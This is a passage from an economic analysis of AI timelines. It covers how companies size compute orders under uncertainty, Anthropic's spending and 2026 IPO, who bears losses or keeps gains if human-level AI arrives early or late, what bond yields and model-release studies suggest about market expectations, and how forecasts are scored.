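This is positive as long as *p* is above one-third. The company should therefore keep adding units until the chance of using the last one has dropped to one-third. In general, it should stop when

chance that demand covers the last unit = cost of an idle unit / (cost of an idle unit + cost of a missing unit).

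If a missing unit of computing capacity costs the company twice as much as an idle one, it should order enough to meet demand in two-thirds of cases. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

Now suppose the company is ordering for 2029. It sees a 60% chance of needing 10 units because AI improves slowly, a 20% chance of needing 30, and a 20% chance of needing 100 because human-level AI has arrived. The chance of needing at least 30 is 40%, which is above one-third, so the company should order 30 even though it will most likely need only 10. It should order 100 only if a missing unit costs at least four times as much as an idle one.

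These costs can change with the size of the order. A company that runs short may be able to rent capacity at short notice. If renting costs twice the contract price, each missing unit costs only an extra $10 million, and the company should order enough to meet demand in only half of cases. A company with too much capacity may be able to rent some out. Both options work badly when every company has made the same mistake, which is likely if they all misjudged when AI would improve.

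### What a one-year delay does

A small surplus of computing capacity is expensive, but a large one can bankrupt the company that ordered it. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave this as the reason for limiting the company's orders. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold each year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion of computing a year to match. But Amodei said "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt" if revenue came to only $800 billion.

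Amodei had a hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive very early, in 2026 or 2027, though he said he could be off by a year or two. Even that margin of error made it reckless to order computing capacity based on his forecast.

The danger is greater for companies that plan for faster growth. Suppose a company expects $100 billion in revenue next year and has signed contracts for $60 billion of computing, which it must pay for whether or not it uses it. Its other costs are 20% of revenue. If demand arrives on time, it makes a profit of $20 billion. If demand is a year late, it has to cover its costs with revenue at this year's level.

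| Growth the company planned for | Revenue if demand is a year late | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $77 billion | +$1.5 billion |
| Doubling | $50 billion | −$20 billion |
| Tripling | $33 billion | −$33 billion |
| Tenfold | $10 billion | −$52 billion |

A business growing at an ordinary pace survives the delay easily, while one that planned for a tenfold rise loses more than five times its revenue. An AI developer can reduce the loss slightly by using spare chips to train its next model. Amodei said profit in his industry comes mostly from forecasting errors, since a developer that underestimates demand sells more of its capacity and keeps less for research.

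Anthropic ended up ordering too little computing capacity. Its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by October, close to the tenfold pace that Amodei had refused to rely on. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. That spending and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations turned an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. If the short-notice price was double the long-term price, the shortage cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in the quarter, which is no threat to a company with more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments.

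Anthropic has since placed much larger orders. By November it had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, and it expected to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion on top of that, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Its customers have promised far less, with only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract in June. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Anthropic's commitments are still far below the $5 trillion over five years that Amodei used as his example of a fatal order, but they leave it much less room for a bad year than it had in February.

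### Who bears the loss if demand comes late

Today's AI already uses a great deal of data-centre capacity, so the late arrival of human-level AI would not by itself leave data centres empty. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew 48% in the third quarter, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Companies would lose money on capacity they had ordered because they expected much more capable AI by a certain year.

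A delay in demand reduces the return on short-lived equipment more than on long-lived buildings. If customers arrive one year late, a server with a six-year life has five years left to earn back its cost, and it must earn about 26% more in each of them to give the same 10% return. A building that lasts 20 years must earn only 12% more in each remaining year. If customers arrive five years late, the server has one year left and the building has 15.

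Buildings, power plants and grid connections should keep more of their value than chips. A grid connection near a city is useful to factories as well as data centres, but a cooling system designed for one generation of chips may have no other use. Old chips can hold their value while capacity is short. For example, Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022, still rented for about $3 an hour in November. Old chips would lose value quickly in a glut, because customers could choose newer ones that do more work with the same electricity.

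A developer that has promised to pay for capacity regardless of use bears the loss on unused capacity until it runs out of money, after which its suppliers bear it. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its products. Google could also provide up to $20 billion of financing for Anthropic's new data centres, and Amazon $15 billion. If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, Google and Amazon could each lose a tenant, a borrower and an investment at the same time.

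If demand falls, chip makers normally lose only future orders and keep the money from chips they have already sold. Lending to customers removes some of that protection. Broadcom, which helps design AI chips, could provide up to $42 billion of financing for Anthropic's data centres, more than any other company.

Landlords can bear the risk of weak demand after a lease ends. Anthropic's leases for these data centres run for five years and cost $125.2 billion in rent, but the buildings should last for decades. If Anthropic leaves when the leases end, its partners, who arrange the sites and power, will need a new tenant. Alphabet has taken on much of this risk for its own suppliers through $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that have not begun.

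Debt makes a delay harder to survive. A developer that builds a $10 billion data centre with $8 billion of loans at 8% interest owes $640 million a year in interest, even if the building is empty. If the building's value falls by 30%, the owners lose their whole $2 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. A company that paid in cash would also lose $3 billion on paper, but it could wait a few years for demand to recover.

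Power suppliers are safest when the buyer must pay for a fixed amount of electricity over 15 or 20 years, as long as the buyer stays solvent. A company that builds a gas plant but finds no such buyer has to sell at the market price, which a glut would lower. If a utility has built lines for a data centre that never opens, its regulator may let it recover the cost from households.

### Who keeps the gains if AI arrives early

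If human-level AI arrives early, the computing capacity would be heavily used, but the companies that paid for it might not keep most of the profit. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) estimates how much of that profit OpenAI and Anthropic would have to keep. Developers measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are small pieces of text.

The paper starts from a price and works backwards. OpenAI raised money in March at a valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic in May at $965 billion. Andrew Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, asks what revenue each would need in ten years to justify that price, using the equation

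price = sum over ten years of *R*ₜ*m*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ + *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*) / [(*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰].

*R*ₜ is revenue in year *t*, *m*ₜ is the share of it left as cash after all costs and investment, *r* is the return investors require, and *g* is growth after year ten. The last part is the terminal value. Peterson sets *g* at 2%, starts *m* at −10% and raises it steadily.

| Required return and final cash margin | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together |
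|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion | $2,790 billion |
| 10% and 40% | $347 billion | $386 billion | $733 billion |
| 15% and 25%, with terminal value halved | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion | $4,557 billion |

In the first case, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow by 49% a year for ten years and Anthropic's by 41%. About three-quarters of the value comes from cash earned after year ten, so a buyer at these prices needs both AI to succeed and the same two companies to stay ahead into the 2040s. AI developers also risk being displaced.

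Peterson then compares the required revenue with what customers might spend. If people and businesses worldwide spent $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036, the two companies would need 56% of it in the first case and 15% in the second. If they spent $2 trillion, the companies would need 140% of it in the first case, which is impossible without other income such as advertising or royalties on new drugs. The calculation shows what a buyer of the shares has to believe, but it can't settle whether they were overpriced, because the spending totals are assumptions and the required revenue ranges from $733 billion to $2.79 trillion.

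PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's May valuation requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. If the margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

**Model developers** would keep high margins if few companies could build the best models. Amodei expects three or four, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive. In the standard textbook model of such a market, the margin over running costs is 1/(number of firms × price sensitivity of demand). If customers cut their use by 1.5% when the price rises by 1%, the margin is 22% with three equal firms and 7% with ten. Developers must also pay for research out of this margin, so even three firms would fall short of Peterson's assumptions unless their models differ enough to keep customers from switching, as Amodei argues they do.

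Early arrival also creates a problem for this argument, as Amodei himself pointed out. If AI can build AI models without much help, that ability could spread, and no company would have a lasting advantage. Prices are already under pressure. New model versions and negotiated discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. On the cloud platform Vercel, customers used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July as in June, but at list prices the July tokens were worth only about 15% more.

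**Chip makers** gain while capacity is short, but that may end when supply catches up or AI helps competitors design chips. Investors seem to doubt that Nvidia's profits will last. In November, its shares cost 13 times expected yearly earnings, near a record low, while Walmart's cost 40 times. In the valuation formula used earlier, that difference equals about five percentage points a year of slower growth or higher risk.

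Power suppliers have the scarcer resource, but a long contract signed in 2026 fixes the price of their power, so the data-centre owner gets most of any later increase in value.

**Customers** gain whatever the others lose to competition, and some will keep much of that gain because they own what AI needs to be useful. In one of Peterson's examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran in its automated laboratory, and the cost of producing a protein fell by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share. Households could gain even more through lower prices, but investors cannot buy a share of those savings.

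### Anthropic's flotation and the fall in technology shares

Investors changed their minds about AI spending during 2026. Technology shares worldwide gained 28.4% in the first half of the year and then fell by more than 11% by early November, according to EconoTimes' *Health Care, Consumer Staples Outpace Tech in Second Half So Far* (2026). They were still about 14% above their level at the start of the year. The article links the fall to concerns about capital spending, debt and "circular financing", in which suppliers fund their own customers. HSBC strategist Alastair Pinder considered the move into safer shares extreme and thought prices already reflected delays in AI spending.

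Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after its October results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason, so the fall doesn't clearly show how investors viewed its spending on data centres.

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November is the best evidence on the other side. Two days earlier, Anthropic had proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold 980 million at $83 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The $81.3 billion total beat the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed the first day 17% higher, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

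By 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, Forlini reported that day. The offer had valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*), so by that date it was worth roughly $2.2 trillion. Peterson also tested valuations of $2 trillion for Anthropic and $1.43 trillion for OpenAI. At those valuations, the two companies would need combined revenue of $5.4 trillion in year ten under the stricter assumptions and $1.4 trillion under the easier ones.

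On the same day, news of OpenAI's flat revenue helped push Nvidia's shares down 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, down 12%. Nvidia's boss had also just faced a difficult Senate hearing. Investors seem willing to pay for a developer whose sales are growing, but they worry about companies whose capacity depends on someone else's sales. They can hold both attitudes without a view on when human-level AI will arrive.

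### Whether the spending reveals anyone's timeline

Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a signal of when human-level AI will arrive because it reflects informed bets by people who stand to lose money. But a company may spend because it fears its rivals, regardless of when it expects that to happen. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of computing a year was much better than buying $300 billion, his interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that it was better if a competitor was buying $1 trillion.

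Suppose a company loses only the sale when it runs short, and a missing unit might cost it twice as much as an idle one. Under the ordering rule, it orders enough to meet any demand that has at least a one-in-three chance. If running short also means losing the customer to a rival for good, a missing unit might cost nine times as much as an idle one, and the company orders enough to meet demand with only a one-in-ten chance. Both cases can produce the same order, so an outsider can't tell from the order how likely the company thinks that demand is.

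Some evidence suggests that rivalry is a motive. Amodei said he had the impression that some other companies had not "written down the spreadsheet". Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence when reviewing the cloud companies' results, found none for Amazon or Alphabet in October. Amazon's chief executive defended the spending by predicting that its cloud business would grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028, which doesn't require human-level AI. In Anthropic's case the two motives are hard to separate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

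A company's spending can also understate its expectations. Amodei ordered far less computing capacity than his own forecast implied because his company couldn't survive if the forecast were off by a year. A richer company with the same forecast could have ordered more, so differences in spending partly reflect differences in cash.

The terms of a contract are probably better evidence of a company's confidence in future demand than its size, since a company with doubts should pay extra for the right to leave. Meta will start renting its Louisiana campus in 2029 and can leave after four years, while some of Anthropic's computing contracts last 20 years. The comparison is imperfect, because a supplier may refuse to build for a young company like Anthropic without a long commitment.

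## What bond prices say about expected arrival

An investor who distrusts both forecasters and the spending plans of technology companies could estimate the arrival date of human-level AI from bond prices. Bond traders lose money when they are wrong, and their prices combine the views of many people. A stronger version of this view, the efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect all public information. If so, anyone who expects human-level AI in 2029 has to explain why so many well-paid traders have not priced it in.

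AI share prices are hard to interpret because a boom would raise the discount rate as well as profits, and some buyers may hold the shares as insurance, as in Chen's model. Government bonds are easier to interpret because their payments don't depend on which company succeeds.

### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) makes the best-known argument from bonds. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be ten times richer in 2040, or if they expect AI to have killed everyone by then. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract money. Real interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect either a boom or extinction, although the rise can't show which they expect.

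Because long-term real rates were low in early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. They thought investors were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years, though they called their argument one of several models people should consider.

A follow-up paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines transformative AI as AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. AI that did most office work and raised growth to 5% would not meet this definition.

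The argument rests on a standard formula:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly extinction risk − uncertainty term.

In symbols,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ* − *γ*²*V*/2.

Impatience (*ρ*) is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. Aversion to uneven consumption (*γ*) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When it is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich gets half as much benefit from another dollar. *V* is the variance of growth. More uncertainty about growth lowers the interest rate because people save more in case things go badly.

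If we ignore uncertainty and extinction, and set impatience at 1% and aversion at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 10% gives 11%. If everyone knows that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in 10 years, the 30-year real rate is the average of 10 years at 3% and 20 years at 11%, or about 8.3%.

### A chance of a boom moves rates much less

Nobody is certain of a boom, and a likely boom gives very different results from a certain one. The table uses the same assumptions but gives the boom only some chance of starting in year ten. If it doesn't start, growth stays at 2%.

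| Chance of the boom | 30-year rate if the boom means 10% growth | 30-year rate if it means 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 8.3% | 21.7% |

A buyer values a bond by averaging over possible futures. If growth stays at 2%, a dollar promised in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today. In the boom, with 10% growth, it is worth 8 cents, because the owner will be so much richer that an extra dollar will matter little. If the boom has a 20% chance, the average is 34 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of 3.6%. Even a much larger boom could only reduce the 8 cents to zero, which would lower the average by less than 2 cents.

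A planner who gives human-level AI a one-in-five chance of causing explosive growth from 2036 should expect long-term interest rates to be only about 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points higher than normal. Many other things move rates by that much.

### What a 3% yield rules out

The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real interest rates. The 30-year version yielded 1.6% in May 2023, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used as evidence for late arrival. It yielded 3.02% on 20 August 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026) and about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok's follow-up).

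These yields are far below 8.3%, so investors are not certain of a widely shared boom in the mid-2030s. Basil Halperin made a similar point in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*. He called the argument a "simple gut check" against growth of 10% or 30% in the near future, but added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5%.

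Turning the yield into a probability requires knowing what the yield would be without AI, which nobody does. If it would be 3%, a yield of 2.95% implies no chance of a boom. If it would be 2%, the same yield is consistent with a 31% chance of 10% growth starting in year ten. The 30-year real rate has averaged only 1.14%, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026). Using that average as the yield without AI would attribute the whole rise to AI and give a chance of 52%.

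The gap between long and short bond yields is a check that doesn't depend on the normal rate. A 31% chance of a boom in year ten should put the 30-year rate about one percentage point above the ten-year rate. The ten-year real yield was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), almost the same as the 30-year yield in September. The dates don't match, but ordinary Treasury bonds show a similarly small gap. This is evidence against investors expecting a boom to begin in the late 2030s. It is weaker evidence about whether they expect one in the next few years, because that would raise both yields.

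### Other reasons for the rise in yields

The yield on ordinary 30-year Treasury bonds rose from 4.63% in late February to 5.66% in early October, and was 5.30% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the increase in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, so expected inflation doesn't seem to be the cause.

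Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the rise in yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, about twice as much as in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). The American government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion for the year.

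AI could raise interest rates even if no one expects a boom for households, because companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) doubts that AI borrowing is the main cause of the rise in long-term yields and blames government deficits instead. When AI shares fell in early November, partly because investors feared tighter rules on data centres, these yields hardly moved. Brooks argues that they should have fallen if data-centre borrowing had been pushing them up. One week is a short test, since companies may not have changed their borrowing plans that quickly. Still, government borrowing is much larger than AI borrowing, so it would be unwise to treat the whole rise as a forecast about AI.

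### Whether growth raises rates in practice

Chow and colleagues tested the formula's prediction that real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which works badly when inflation is changing. Chow and colleagues used yields on inflation-linked bonds where they could, and professional forecasts of inflation for a wider group of up to 89 countries. They also subtracted an estimate of the risk that each government would default.

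In the 2023 version, a rise of one percentage point in expected long-term growth was associated with a rise of about half a point in the ten-year real rate, averaged across the estimates. The June 2026 version still finds that real rates are higher when expected and actual growth are higher, according to a summary in Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). Several earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or negative relationship.

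In the worked case, each point of growth adds a full point to the rate. With an effect of half a point, a guaranteed jump to 10% growth in year ten would raise the 30-year rate by about 2.8 points instead of 5.3. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the changes in real rates, so other factors account for most of the movement in rates.

The data also contain nothing like an AI boom. To limit the influence of outliers, the main analysis left out cases where growth forecasts changed by more than half a percentage point from one survey to the next. A jump in growth from 2% to 10% would be 16 times that cutoff. The relationship might hold at that scale, but no country has bond market data that could test it.

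The evidence on extinction is even less direct. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though neither involves a danger to everyone at once.

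Faster growth may also not reduce people's desire to save. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". Extra money soon matters less to people if growth only gives them more of what they already have, but if it brings a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life, they may want to save as much as possible to pay for it. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could stop a boom from raising interest rates, although expected extinction would still raise them.

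### Yields fell when new models came out

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at changes in yields instead of their level. If investors learn something about the future from the release of a better AI model, bond prices should move around that date. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

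Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell around AI model releases, although the simple theory predicts that good news about AI should push them up. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the models, and lasted for about six weeks afterward. The average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. A fall of 0.1 points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years by about 3%.

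The study used the median Metaculus forecast for general AI to separate good news from bad. The forecast moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around those 17.

Bond prices move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi ran three tests to see whether this could be chance:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of made-up release dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and measured how yields moved around them. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, so large a movement would occur by chance about 4% of the time for all releases, and 0.7% for the 17 that moved forecasts earlier. These figures allow for the number of different bonds they tested.
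- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but slid the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's. The corresponding figures were 8% and 3%.
- **Matching sizes.** They checked whether yields fell more around releases that moved the Metaculus forecast further towards the present. They did. The correlation for ten-year Treasury bonds was 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

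The results are weaker over a window of 30 trading days on each side of a release. For all releases together, the chance of a movement this large was 13% on the first test and 15% on the second, and the correlation in the third test largely disappeared. The evidence that the initial fall lasted is therefore weaker than the evidence that it happened.

The result held in several checks, including controls for economic news. Removing any single release changed it little, though removing certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. More than half of the release dates fall in 2025, including three within a week in November, so many of the windows overlap and the sample contains less independent evidence than 30 separate events would. Nvidia's shares also showed no lasting reaction to either kind of release, which is odd because news about AI that changes government bond prices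 would be expected to affect the share price of a company that makes AI chips.

### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Lower expected growth is the explanation that fits the basic formula. With an aversion of 2, each release would have lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or roughly 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, each could have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. But changes in that chance can't be the whole explanation, because they would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, and the bonds' relative prices also moved. Both numbers seem implausibly large. Investors are unlikely to have cut their growth forecasts by 1.5 points after three years of improving AI.

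**Gains that go to other people** offer a more plausible answer. The formula's growth term refers to the consumption of whoever buys the bonds. If AI makes the owners of AI companies rich but bond buyers expect their own consumption to shrink by 2% a year, the worked case gives a rate of −1%, however fast the whole economy grows. The economist Caleb Maresca built such a model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate drops to nearly zero, and the extra return investors get for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

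The economist Ricardo Caballero proposes a related mechanism that can work without anyone getting poorer. Wealthy households save a larger share of any gain than other households do, so an AI boom that mainly benefits them increases total savings. Some of that money goes into government bonds, which raises their price and lowers their yield.

The finance researchers Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron favor **safer government debt** as the explanation for the fall in yields. Faster growth would bring in more tax, so good news about AI makes it more likely that the American government can afford its debts. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, from the large bond manager PIMCO, similarly describes bondholders as having a bet on AI. It attributes about half of the fall in yields to a lower term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long bonds. But if investors had become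 less worried about default, the cost of insuring against it should have fallen, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sustained change in that cost.

**Competition for wealth before arrival** would push rates up instead. In an earlier model by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the people who own the most capital when AI replaces human labour get the largest share of what the AI produces. Everyone therefore wants to own capital before then, and lenders demand a high interest rate because they can't buy capital with money they have lent. One-year rates reach 10% to 16% in the model. Maresca says that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks. Even an investor who was certain that AI was coming could not be sure whether interest rates would rise or fall.

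None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Those releases may not really have been disappointing. A separate Metaculus forecast of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly on average around both groups, by 0.5 percentage points for the disappointing releases and 1.3 for the others. But that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023, so it provides little evidence about later releases.

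### Open-weight models

The results also seem to depend on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. Companies such as Meta and DeepSeek have published models this way. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, confirmed that yields fell around closed releases but found that they rose by roughly 0.1 points around the typical open-weight release. With both kinds included, the total effect was much smaller and hard to distinguish from zero.

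This would make sense if investors expect closed models to concentrate the gains among a few owners and open ones to spread them more widely. Bond buyers would then expect a larger share of the benefits from open models and have less reason to save. But the result is uncertain, because there are so few open releases that a handful of dates could account for the difference. Andrews and Farboodi also got similar results when they extended their original study to a longer period and added releases by Meta and DeepSeek.

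### What a planner can infer

Bond yields are good evidence that investors don't confidently expect a boom to make most people much richer within the next decade or two, but they are of little use for estimating when AI will be able to do most jobs. Human-level AI could arrive in 2030 without clearly affecting today's yields if it spreads slowly, raises growth to only 4% or 5%, or enriches mainly its owners. Deficits and bond sales also affect yields, and could hide the effect of a 20% chance of an extreme boom.

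The release studies suggest that investors take AI seriously enough to trade government bonds on it, but they don't show when investors expect human-level AI to arrive. Chow and colleagues' theory would have explained a rise in yields after each release, and at least three other theories can explain the fall that occurred. A planner can therefore find a model that supports treating either rising or falling yields as a signpost for early arrival.

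Testing a long-lived investment against a range of interest rates makes more sense than choosing one rate from a theory. An inflation-adjusted payment of $100 due in 30 years is worth about $41 today at a real interest rate of 3%, $9 at 8.3%, and almost $100 at a rate near zero. A pension fund or power company that can survive only one of these cases is betting on how AI will affect interest rates, even if it has no opinion about when AI will arrive.

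### Why low rates are not easy money for believers

If markets are wrong, someone who expects an early boom should be able to profit. Chow and colleagues suggested borrowing cheaply now or betting that rates will rise, both of which are riskier than they sound. They estimated that the error would leave at least $1 trillion in profit unclaimed in the Treasury market alone.

An investor who bets on higher rates borrows the $41 bond and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less. If the 30-year real rate jumps to 8.3% tomorrow, the bond costs $9 and the investor makes $32. If the rate drops by one percentage point, the bond costs $55 and the investor loses $14. If it drops to nearly zero, as in Maresca's 2026 model, the investor loses about $59, which is more than the bond's original price, and could go bankrupt despite being right about AI.

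The bet may also take a long time to pay, because it makes money only when other investors change their minds, which might not happen until shortly before the boom. Until then, the investor owes the bond's yield and may have to put up more cash whenever the bond's price rises. Because yields fall around the release of new models, the bet loses money on the days when AI news is best. Aschenbrenner's fund held different assets, but its forced sale in July shows that investors who borrow may have to close a bet before their forecast comes true.

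Borrowing just to spend is also risky. A household that borrows $100,000 for ten years at 4% above inflation will owe about $148,000 in today's money. That is easy to repay if AI makes everyone richer, but an office worker whose wages collapse could lose their home. The winnings from any of these trades are worth less if AI has already made people rich, and worth nothing if it has killed them.

A bet against bonds can also succeed for reasons other than AI. An investor who in May 2023 shorted a 30-year inflation-protected bond with a single payment at maturity, at a yield of 1.6%, would have seen its price fall by about a quarter in real terms by September 2026. That is a good result before financing costs, but heavy government borrowing may have caused most of the fall.

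These obstacles also weaken the case for inferring the arrival date from bond prices. Markets correct mistakes when traders can profit from noticing them, and traders who do so repeatedly end up managing more money. No trader has a record of dating technological revolutions, and a correct forecast of this one may not pay. Many owners of long-term bonds also aren't trying to forecast anything. Kotok suspects that few of them accepted the Treasury's September offer to buy back bonds because they need the bonds to match payments they have promised decades ahead. An insurer in that position will probably keep its bonds whether it expects human-level AI in 2030 or 2060.

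## How scenarios and forecasts are checked against outcomes

A forecast that gives a date and a probability can be checked against the outcome and scored with simple arithmetic. Scenarios are harder to check because most have no probability to score. Bond yields can never be shown to be wrong about human-level AI, because they also reflect deficits, inflation and much else.

### Scoring a forecast

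The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose one analyst gave an event a 20% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened. Their scores are

(1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Lower scores are better, so the second analyst did better. If the event hadn't happened, the analysts would have scored 0.04 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful score to beat.

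The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If an event has probability *p* and an analyst forecasts *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), where lower is better. The analyst can't change the second term, and the first is zero only if *q* equals *p*. If an event has a 20% chance, an analyst who says 60% to get attention should expect a score of 0.32, compared with 0.16 for saying 20%.

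Separating skill from luck takes many questions. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasters with prices on the prediction market Polymarket for only 16 races. The forecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. About two-fifths of the gap comes from Iowa, where the forecasters gave the winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%.

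AI forecasts can be scored the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people estimated, among other things, the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

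### Checking a scenario

A planner can check a scenario's signposts as new data come out, but the scenario is right only if its steps happen in roughly the predicted order and for the predicted reasons. In Citrini's scenario, for example, discounts on software lead to layoffs, which lead to a recession. If an oil shock caused the recession instead, unemployment might still reach 10%, but Citrini's explanation would be wrong.

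It is harder to tell whether a scenario improved anyone's decisions. The call-centre tenant might pay $600,000 for the right to leave early and never use it, but the payment can still have been a sound decision, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. To judge the decision, the tenant needs a record of the lease they would otherwise have signed and of what they knew at the time. Without that record, they could easily credit the scenario with whatever went well.

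### Almost everyone expected too little

Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters and the general public but still expected too little progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks that if they said something would happen in six months, assuming six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

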